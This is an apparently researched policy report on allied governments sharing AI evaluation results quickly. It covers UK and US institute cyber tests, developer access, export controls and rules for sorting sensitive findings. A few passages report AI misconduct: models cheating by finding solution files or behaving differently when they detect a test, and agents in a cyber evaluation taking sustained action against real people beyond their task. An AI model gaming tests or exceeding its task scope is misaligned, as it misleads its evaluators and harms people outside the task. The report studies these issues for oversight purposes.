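# Near-real-time sharing of AI evaluation results among allied governments, and the shared security baseline it needs

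## What AI evaluations are and why allied governments want each other's results

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer's safeguards stop people from getting harmful help from it. Companies test their own models, and since late 2023 governments have done so too, through small technical institutes that look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A few of these institutes see the most advanced models before release, but most governments do not, even though the same models reach their banks, hospitals and citizens soon afterwards.

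A proposed exchange would narrow that gap by having allied governments share test results in near real time, meaning within hours or a few days of a finding. Every member would protect the material to a common security standard. Parts of this exist already, but as far as public records show, the fast channel does not.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is a good example because it covers every stage of the work.

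An evaluation starts with the risk it is meant to test. AISI wanted to know whether a model could attack an organisation's network without a skilled human steering it. Many AI tests measure something related to what their builders care about, but not the thing itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government testers, recommends that evaluators write down exactly what they are measuring, and why, before they run anything.

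AISI tested the model with "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also built a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

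The next step is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. AISI told the model explicitly to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) on each attempt at the range. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers who keep adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will instead overstate the model's ability. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests splitting a question set into a handful of items for exploring, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the rest for the final run only.

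Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a 32-step simulated network attack, it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample. With three successes, a standard 95% range for the true success rate (the Wilson interval, treating the attempts as independent) runs from about 11% to 60%. A tester could also fairly summarize the same ten runs as a 30% success rate per attempt or as about an 83% chance that an attacker gets in at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵, assuming a 30% chance each time).

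Some uncertainties can't be expressed as an interval. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed a second range that focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so its skill with industrial systems remains largely unknown. Models also sometimes cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment, or behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Evaluators read the transcripts to catch this, but they sometimes miss it.

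The last step is the report. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in, and it urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. No one was obliged to follow this advice. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that an institute can find a dangerous capability and still have no power to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Much of a result's value therefore depends on who receives it and what they can do about it.

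### What a test leaves behind

"Sharing results" can mean very different things, since one evaluation produces several kinds of material.

| Material | In the Mythos Preview test | What another government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | The model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself | Decide whether to warn network operators |
| Scores | 3 takeovers in 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Compare models and judge how firm the finding is |
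| Transcripts | The record of what the model did in each attempt | Look for cheating, bugs and refusals; study the attack |
| Test tasks | The flag challenges and the simulated network | Run the same test on another model |
| Methods | Prompts, tools, token budgets and scoring rules | Repeat the test or find fault with it |
| The model itself | Access to Mythos Preview | Run tests of its own |

Headline findings are the easiest evaluation results to share but the least informative. When CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about 8 months behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the same model performs about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before it. These findings probably don't conflict, because AISI measured only cyber skill while CAISI combined a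 broader set of benchmarks. But a minister who saw only the headline findings, without the scores and methods, might think the allies disagree.

The items in the lower rows are more useful to a fellow tester but also riskier to share. A reader can learn how to carry out an attack from a transcript of a successful one. Test tasks lose their value if they leak into the data companies use to train their next models, because a model that has seen the questions will score higher than its abilities warrant. Evaluators call this contamination. The model itself belongs to the developer, so an institute cannot simply pass it on.

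### The government testers

AISI, founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, which are run before a developer releases a model. They also note that it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on companies' goodwill, which looked shaky in autumn 2026. Several other national institutes use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect.

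CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a mission that, in Wählisch's account, puts more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Its 2026 publications include assessments of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, first DeepSeek V4 Pro and then GLM-5.2, which according to NIST came out on 16 June.

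The EU AI Office has a safety unit that does work like that of the national institutes, but unlike them, the office is a regulator. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

Japan and Singapore set up institutes in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Canada and South Korea then announced plans for their own, South Korea at a summit in Seoul that May. France has the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Australia also has an institute. Some of these bodies have recently published work on evaluation methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a Singaporean paper on testing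 whole AI systems rather than models alone, a Canadian one on what evaluators should disclose, and a French one on what to test first when money and staff are short. On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to create an institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), though by September the government had yet to settle much of what the institute would do.

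### The Network

These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, here "the Network"). It grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it there as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU.

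According to CSIS, the Network's founding text set no specific goals or mechanisms. It only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and exchanging evaluations. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the Network in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as more a gathering of different entities than an entity in its own right.

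In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network's members renamed it, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The American host, CAISI (2026), said it would use the Network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for rigorous measurement.

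Two months later the members published eight points of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and honest estimates of uncertainty. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what information evaluators should share, and what they should hold back, as an open question.

The first full guidance document followed in July 2026. It covers only tests that software can grade automatically, mostly question-and-answer sets. The members left out how to interpret results, how to test safeguards, and how to test agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Much of the advice also applies to agents, and the Network plans to cover them next. But a cyber range is an agent test, so the common guidance does not yet cover the tests that produced some of 2026's most alarming findings.

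### Why governments want each other's results

A developer can release a model in many countries at once. If British testers find that such a model can break into company networks, Korean and Kenyan companies already face the same risk, whether or not anyone has told their governments.

Few of those governments could find out for themselves. According to the OECD essay, public institutes compete for engineers against far richer AI companies, and many countries lack the money or expertise to test the latest systems at all. Access to the models is also uneven. Adan and colleagues argue that sharing at least some results would keep every institute informed even if only some get models to test. This seems to be the strongest argument for sharing, because a country without access to the models can't make up for that on its own.

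Officials tend to like the argument that sharing results avoids duplicated work, but it needs qualifying. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder cyber range than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 in model usage. Since building the test took far more effort than running it, most of the saving would come from sharing tasks, which are among the hardest things to share. Duplicated runs also have some value, because an independent repeat is one of the better ways to catch errors like the misconfiguration that Zero Energy turned out to contain.

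Evaluation results are also more useful when they are shared quickly. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, now match the cyber performance of closed models 4 to 7 months older. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A finding about a closed model therefore roughly predicts what anyone, including criminals, may be able to run on their own machines within about half a year. If the report arrives three months late, about half the time to prepare is gone.

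By itself, though, this supports sharing within weeks. The argument for hours or days has to come from somewhere else, and release dates are the likeliest place. By Constantin's account, AISI had an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra on its range between 10 and 13 November 2026, and it published on 1 December. OpenAI launched the model in between, about two weeks before AISI's report appeared. Had AISI sent its result to other capitals on 14 November, they would have had it before the launch. (It may have done so privately.)

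The gain would have been modest in this case. OpenAI itself gave the model a "Critical" cyber rating at launch, so allies had some warning without AISI's results, and AISI had tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the public version. An ally would have got an independent check on the company's rating and a few days' head start, which is useful only to a government that can act in that time.

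Adan and colleagues warn, however, that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared with other governments. They also warn that governments may not want to share national-security findings with every member of a group this mixed.

### What exists today

Some national institutes test models before release. The Network is a forum whose members have run joint tests and agreed on guidance for one class of evaluation. Some pairs of governments have gone further. The OECD essay describes a 2024 arrangement between Britain and the United States for joint tests on publicly accessible models, staff exchanges and reciprocal sharing of information about AI risks and capabilities. It also describes a similar partnership between Britain and Canada that covers computing resources as well.

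No government has publicly described a standing channel for sharing unpublished results with a group of allies within hours or days. There is also no public agreement on how to mark results by sensitivity, what minimum security each recipient must have, or which body would run the system. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the Network might one day have an information clearing house, with secure protocols like those that financial intelligence units use with help from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. Two years later, the Network's main published product is advice on how to run tests. Governments may well be sharing findings privately, and the British–American arrangement allows it, but no public account shows how fast any such sharing is or what it covers.

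## Who controls access to the models and the results

Governments can share only what their testers find, and testers can learn little about a model without access to it. A handful of American companies own the strongest closed models, and during 2026 the White House also began deciding which foreigners could have them and when. Any exchange of results would therefore depend on permissions that most of its members do not control.

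### How testers get hold of a model

Once a model is on sale, any institute can test it as a paying customer. By then criminals can use it too, and the public version's safeguards will block many of the requests testers most want to try. Governments have four ways to get better access than a customer has.

| Route | Can the tester insist? | What the tester can see | Passing findings to other governments |
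|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's arrangements with developers | No | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Probably depends on each developer's terms |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | No | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Agencies share within the US government; the announcement does not mention allies |
| US framework for models with strong hacking ability | No | Closed models, up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them | Nondisclosure terms apply; the text is secret |
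| EU AI Act | Yes | Models on the EU market, if necessary down to the source code | Possible with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |

AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to models, so developers can attach conditions. What AISI may tell other governments therefore presumably varies by developer.

CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, but more is public about them. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements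 allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing helps CAISI study dangerous abilities properly, but the findings may start out classified, and an ally would then need formal permission to see them.

The US framework came later and has a narrower purpose. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold. If it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can refuse to give the government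 access.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, who would get it before the public. On that wording, American agencies could have a model for well over a month before the public does. Press accounts tend to shorten the period to 30 days before release.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the final text to companies at a meeting that week. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement anyway, according to Fortune (2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

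What outsiders know of it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August lists the main terms:

- The framework covers closed models only, not open-weight ones.
- The government must keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not one office.

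Officials also encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release. The definition of a covered model is loose. One source told Axios that it amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

The order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments, which is the gap that matters for allies. It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios put that question to the EU and Britain for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, and because there are no public criteria for trusted partners.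 It proposes that NIST publish such criteria. The proposal is aimed mainly at American infrastructure companies, but published criteria would also give an ally something to work towards.

Only the EU can compel a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show that it complies with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by deeper technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators, which gives the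 EU some information without testing.

This power has two limits that matter for an exchange. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the Commission's claim is strongest after release, when a warning is least useful. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. To pass findings on, the Commission could use Article 78, which lets it exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU. AISI and CAISI test models but are not regulators, so this provision probably does not cover them.

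### From the June cut-off to November

Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. DW describes Fable as open to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos mostly to organisations it had vetted. Late on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop the company from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, 2026). The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

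Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban had no exception for allied governments in the wording that Anthropic made public, so it covered British government testers as foreign nationals.

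Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met three days later in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models despite the restrictions. The partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders did not agree on a scheme. In a joint statement, they promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

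The scheme shares its name with the trusted partners in Trump's order, but neither would necessarily help a government tester. The discussion at Evian was about using the models to build stronger cyber defences, and a bank or ministry that gets a model for that purpose gets the working product. An institute testing for the worst the model can do needs a copy with its safeguards off and permission to attempt attacks with it. A country could therefore become a trusted partner and still have no pre-deployment results of its own.

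The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Its letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement even for "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. So by July the government had restrained both of the companies whose models AISI most often writes about, Anthropic by legal order and OpenAI by request.

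In September, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and did not give it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) compiles these accounts.

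It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. Politico wrote that the company appeared to have agreed to it so far. Anthropic would not comment, though it said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners as quickly as possible. A senior official told Politico that having the US review models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, in September the White House may simply have enforced a sequence of testing that it already expected.

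On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI models before release. Reuters summarised that report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the Telegraph was at first the only source for the reversal. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

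Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. But the request was made before the Politico story, and Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by then, so AISI probably went without access for longer.

The best public evidence that access returned is AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's launch. OpenAI was therefore sharing unreleased models with the institute again. The test does not show that Anthropic was doing so, or that the White House had given up its claim to first access, since American agencies may well have had the model earlier.

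### America first, or allies at the same time

The senior official who spoke to Politico said the United States made the September request because it wants its own systems secure before partners get a new model. The June order makes this thinking clearer. It gave agencies 30 days to start hardening government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the new models themselves where appropriate. It also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs.

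There is a serious argument for restricting early access. A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them favours whoever gets it first. A month of exclusive use gives defenders that advantage, and each extra holder increases the risk of a leak. A foreign institute that held a copy without safeguards would be an obvious target for spies.

The argument is weaker than it looks, however, because American and allied networks run much of the same software. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. An ally that learns of the danger late will tend to install the update late. American banks also do business with the exposed allied banks. At Evian, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called safe access to the best models a "mutual interest" and noted that the two financial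 systems are interconnected, The National reported. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, asked for intensive coordination with Washington.

Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, goes further and argues that American companies cannot keep the United States itself safe without help from G7 partners. He overstates the scope of the June directive, which covered two Anthropic models, not American AI in general. But AISI's record supports his claim about the value of G7 help, because when British testers find a flaw in an American model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for American users too.

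The September request also fitted its stated purpose badly. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to the models that the two companies launched on 22 September. If that is right, the companies put those models on sale without giving AISI early access, which denied Britain time to prepare and did not keep the models from attackers abroad. The case for waiting is much stronger for a model like Mythos 5.1, which stayed with a set of American organisations, because ordinary criminals were not about to use it against allied hospitals. It seems sensible to withhold a model from allies only while it is also withheld from the rest of the world.

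### Whether results can replace access

If allies cannot get the models in time, fast results might be the next best thing, and for some purposes they would be better. Suppose American agencies get a model 30 days before its public launch, finish a first round of tests in a week, and send the headline finding to allies the next day. An ally would then have 22 days before launch to warn its network operators. If the ally instead got no results but could test the model itself from launch day, it would have its answer about four days after launch, assuming it worked as fast as AISI did in its November test. That is 26 days later than if it had been sent the American finding. A health ministry that only needs to know whether to bring forward its software updates should prefer getting the results early to testing the model later.

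For other purposes, results are a poor substitute for access to the model. American testers choose what to test, and they have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards hold in Korean or whether it can attack a French railway's signalling system. An ally without the model cannot run follow-up tests, or repeat a test after the developer changes the safeguards. It also has to take the reported result on trust, which is a problem when the government sending it has its own companies to promote. Under the US framework, an ally might learn only that the NSA had put a model above the threshold, with no way of knowing what the threshold was.

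A bigger difficulty is that the same government can control both access to the models and the evaluation results. If a fast exchange had existed in September, the United States would have been the most likely source of results on the same models it was asking companies to keep from Britain. It might still have sent them, because a one-line warning takes little effort to send and is far less dangerous to share than a copy of the model. But the framework's nondisclosure terms and classified tests would have weighed against sharing, and no public document obliges the United States to send anything.

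Shared evaluation results can replace access to a model fairly well when the obstacle is practical, such as a country having too few engineers or no secure place to keep an unreleased model. Allies cannot rely on them when the obstacle is political, because a government that holds back the model may also hold back the finding. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that any member that asks a developer to delay an ally's access must give that ally at least the main finding before launch. No government has publicly offered such a commitment.

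If AISI lost access to a new model, governments that have no access of their own and depend on British results would also be left without test results for it. If two testers have good access, an exchange can survive the loss of one, but in September 2026 AISI's access depended on the US government, which runs the other tester. The EU's legal power gives it some protection, though only for models on its own market, and some Europeans conclude more broadly that they need more AI of their own. Everyone else could rely on the exchange only as long as the US government was willing to let someone outside the United States test the models, or to report what its own testers found.

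## Which results can be shared, and with whom

A government willing to share its testers' findings with allies still has to decide how much to share. One evaluation can produce anything from a one-line warning to the full record of a working attack, and few governments would send the full record to all ten members of the Network. Somebody has to sort the material first, and if the channel is meant to work within hours, the rules for sorting it must be in place before testers find anything.

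### Two questions and three tiers

Thurnherr (2025) proposed a set of such rules in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, written from the point of view of Britain and the United States, the two countries with the most information to give away. Members had promised at the Network's first meeting to share evaluation results "as appropriate", and Thurnherr tries to work out what that should mean.

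It applies two questions to each piece of information that would be useful to share. The first is whether the information could include sensitive or proprietary material, such as a developer's trade secrets. The second is whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. Each answer can be yes, no or unclear, and the worse answer decides the tier.

| Tier | Answers | What belongs there | Who gets it |
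|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Evaluation standards, risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | The whole Network |
| "Gray Area" | At least one unclear, neither yes | Results of tests on released models, pre-deployment results sent after release, detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, unfinished research | Depends on the case |
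| "High Trust" | Yes to at least one | Pre-deployment results sent before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, model weights | Not the Network by default, but possibly a trusted ally |

Evaluation standards are easy to share, because a document about which models to test and how is of little use to a thief. Results on released models are harder to share, because a developer may still resent a detailed account of its product's weaknesses. Thurnherr therefore makes the decision depend on the level of detail.

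Cyber incident reports, in this framework, cover security incidents at the AI companies themselves. Other institutes would want to know if someone had stolen a powerful model so they could prepare for its misuse. But a report detailed enough to be useful could also reveal the company's weaknesses to other thieves. Thurnherr would withhold detailed reports from the full Network but allows that it might receive vaguer ones.

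Pre-deployment results get the same treatment until the model is released. Thurnherr worries that a leak would help the developer's competitors or rival states, and that the developer would then stop trusting the institute.

### The results that matter most before launch

These rules are awkward for a near-real-time exchange. Evaluation standards can wait for the next meeting, but allies need some results within hours. Those are mostly pre-deployment results, which Thurnherr would not send to the Network by default. Under them, AISI could have told one or two trusted allies about GPT-6.2 Astra in the few days between its test and the launch. The other members would have had to wait until the launch, and AISI could still have decided not to tell them.

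Bilateral sharing avoids the problem for some countries, but it scales badly. Ten members make 45 pairs, each of which might need its own terms, and a country with no models or test results has little to offer in return. A standing group of a few trusted governments under one set of terms would be simpler, but the framework has no tier for such a group.

A more basic weakness is that the framework never weighs the benefit of sharing against the risk. If the answer to either question is yes, the information stays out of the Network, however useful it would be there. Thurnherr lists the benefits as consensus, trust and greater capacity at other institutes, and mentions early warning only in passing, when discussing stolen models. If the main purpose of an exchange is to let a hospital network patch its systems before a dangerous model goes on sale, that leaves out most of the case for sharing.

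Thurnherr concedes that the paper's categories are too broad and that results on some topics are much more sensitive than others, and recommends splitting the categories up. A "pre-deployment result" contains several kinds of information, and some are much safer to send than others.

### The Canadian guidance

In July 2026, Canada's AI safety institute published guidance that helps with the splitting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of ISED, the Canadian industry department. The guidance takes the opposite starting point to Thurnherr, with openness as the default and a short list of exceptions.

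At a minimum, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings of the model, the uncertainties, and any conflict of interest. Beyond that, the right level of detail depends on who is reading:

- The public should get enough to understand the result, but nothing that would help someone misuse a model.
- Trusted actors, such as governments and networks of evaluators, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
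- Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them.

The exceptions cover three kinds of material. First, some test datasets are dangerous in themselves, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require questions and answers about building one. The guidance allows an evaluator to share these only with vetted recipients who need them. Everyone else gets an account of how the evaluator made and checked the dataset, perhaps with some invented examples. Second, techniques for defeating a model's safeguards are too dangerous to publish. Third, evaluators should hold back a large proportion of their test questions to limit contamination, though how large is still under debate.

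The Canadians are more willing than Thurnherr to share methods. They say jailbreak methods could be sent securely to the Network's members. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the Gray Area, because malicious actors could learn from a leak how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

Each document also leaves out considerations that a usable sorting rule needs. The Canadian guidance does not list commercial confidentiality, the subject of Thurnherr's first question, among its reasons for withholding results. It also does not treat a result differently according to whether the model is on sale yet. Thurnherr does not ask about contamination, though a leaked test task can ruin months of work without harming national security.

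### Sorting one evaluation

Suppose an institute gets an unreleased model three weeks before launch, with its safeguards switched off. The institute tests the model on a private simulation of a hospital's computer network, and the model takes over the network in 9 of 12 attempts. The table shows one reasonable way to sort the resulting information by who may receive it. "Nobody" means nobody outside the institute, except the developer when it needs the material to fix something.

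| Item | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: the model can take over a well-run network unaided | Small trusted group, and the Network without the developer's name | Public |
| Score: 9 of 12 attempts | Small trusted group | Public |
| Configuration: model version, tools, token limit, safeguards off | Small trusted group | Public, minus anything the developer owns |
| Transcripts | Nobody, until the institute has read them | Small trusted group, with working attack code removed |
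| Tasks: the simulated network itself | Nobody | Nobody, though the public gets a description |
| Elicitation method | General approach to the Network, exact prompts to the small trusted group | The same |

The finding is the part worth sharing quickly. The version for the full Network can leave out who made the model, because a health ministry doesn't need to know that to bring forward its software updates. An informed reader might still guess, since only a handful of companies could have built such a model. But this version wouldn't reveal the launch date or the product name, which are probably the details a competitor would most like to have.

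Transcripts need the most care. Constantin reports that in AISI's Zero Energy test the models built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A transcript of such a run might contain an attack tool that works outside the simulation. If the transcript reveals a flaw in real software, the software's maker should hear about it before any ally does.

A transcript can also contain information about people unconnected with the test. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. The agents had internet access, as an attacker would. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls and live monitoring it added before resuming most of its work around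 the start of October. An institute that had promised to send every transcript within hours could have passed those people's details to several governments before anyone had read the file.

The elicitation row is the same before and after launch. Commercial secrets become safer to share once a model is out, but the risk of misuse can increase. A prompt that brings out a model's hacking skill is of little use to a criminal who can't get the model, but after launch it may work on a product that anyone can buy.

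The AI Security Institute's public report on Claude Mythos Preview fits the right-hand column fairly well, because it gave the scores and settings but no transcripts or test tasks.

With a table like this, the institute can do most of the sorting before the test begins, when only the model's performance is unknown. The finding then doesn't have to wait while somebody reads thousands of pages of transcripts. A person still has to review the whole package before the institute sends it, because the result may be something nobody planned for, and items that are harmless separately may reveal more together. ISED recommends checking what a reader could infer from the shared material, which is harder than checking each item against a list.

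The table would also differ for another subject. In a biology test, even the finding may be dangerous if it names the step in making a pathogen where the model helped most. The full Network might then get only a statement that the model had crossed an agreed level of concern.

### Would developers stop cooperating?

Developers share unreleased models on the understanding that the tester will be discreet. Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares their information too widely, companies with no legal duty to cooperate may withhold information, and the institute may not know what to ask for. This is a serious threat to AISI, which depends on developers' goodwill. If an exchange annoyed developers enough, it would have no new results to share.

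There is little evidence on how likely this is. As far as anyone has reported, AISI's access was interrupted in September 2026 after a White House request, not because a developer complained about loose handling. That is only mildly reassuring, since there was no fast exchange at the time that could have prompted such a complaint.

Developers would benefit from sharing too. Ten governments that trust one another's results have less reason to ask for ten separate copies of a model, each of which could be stolen. Thurnherr similarly argues that institutes with aligned methods spare companies conflicting demands. Whether companies agree probably depends on how much control they keep. A testing agreement could list in advance which items go to which governments, and give the developer a few hours to correct factual errors. It should not give the developer a veto, because a company may most want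 to block the results its government's allies most need.

The alternative is to let developers warn foreign governments themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would do so reliably. It scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, so an ally that relied on them would depend on the company's discretion. The study measured written commitments, not conduct, and a company may do more than it has promised.

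The objection seems strong against sharing transcripts and detailed scores, but weak against sharing only the finding a week or two early. OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" rating itself, so an advance warning to allies would have shortened the company's secrecy by a few days.

### Leaks that help attackers

Each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. If each government had a 2% chance of leaking a given item (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three recipients and 17% with nine. Encryption and access controls can lower the risk from each recipient, but not to zero.

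The damage from a leak depends on what leaks. Thurnherr argues that even results can be dangerous, because they may give a malicious actor ideas it would not have had otherwise. That worry is fair for unpublished work on biological weapons, but less convincing for the headline result of a cyber test, which AISI tends to publish within weeks anyway.

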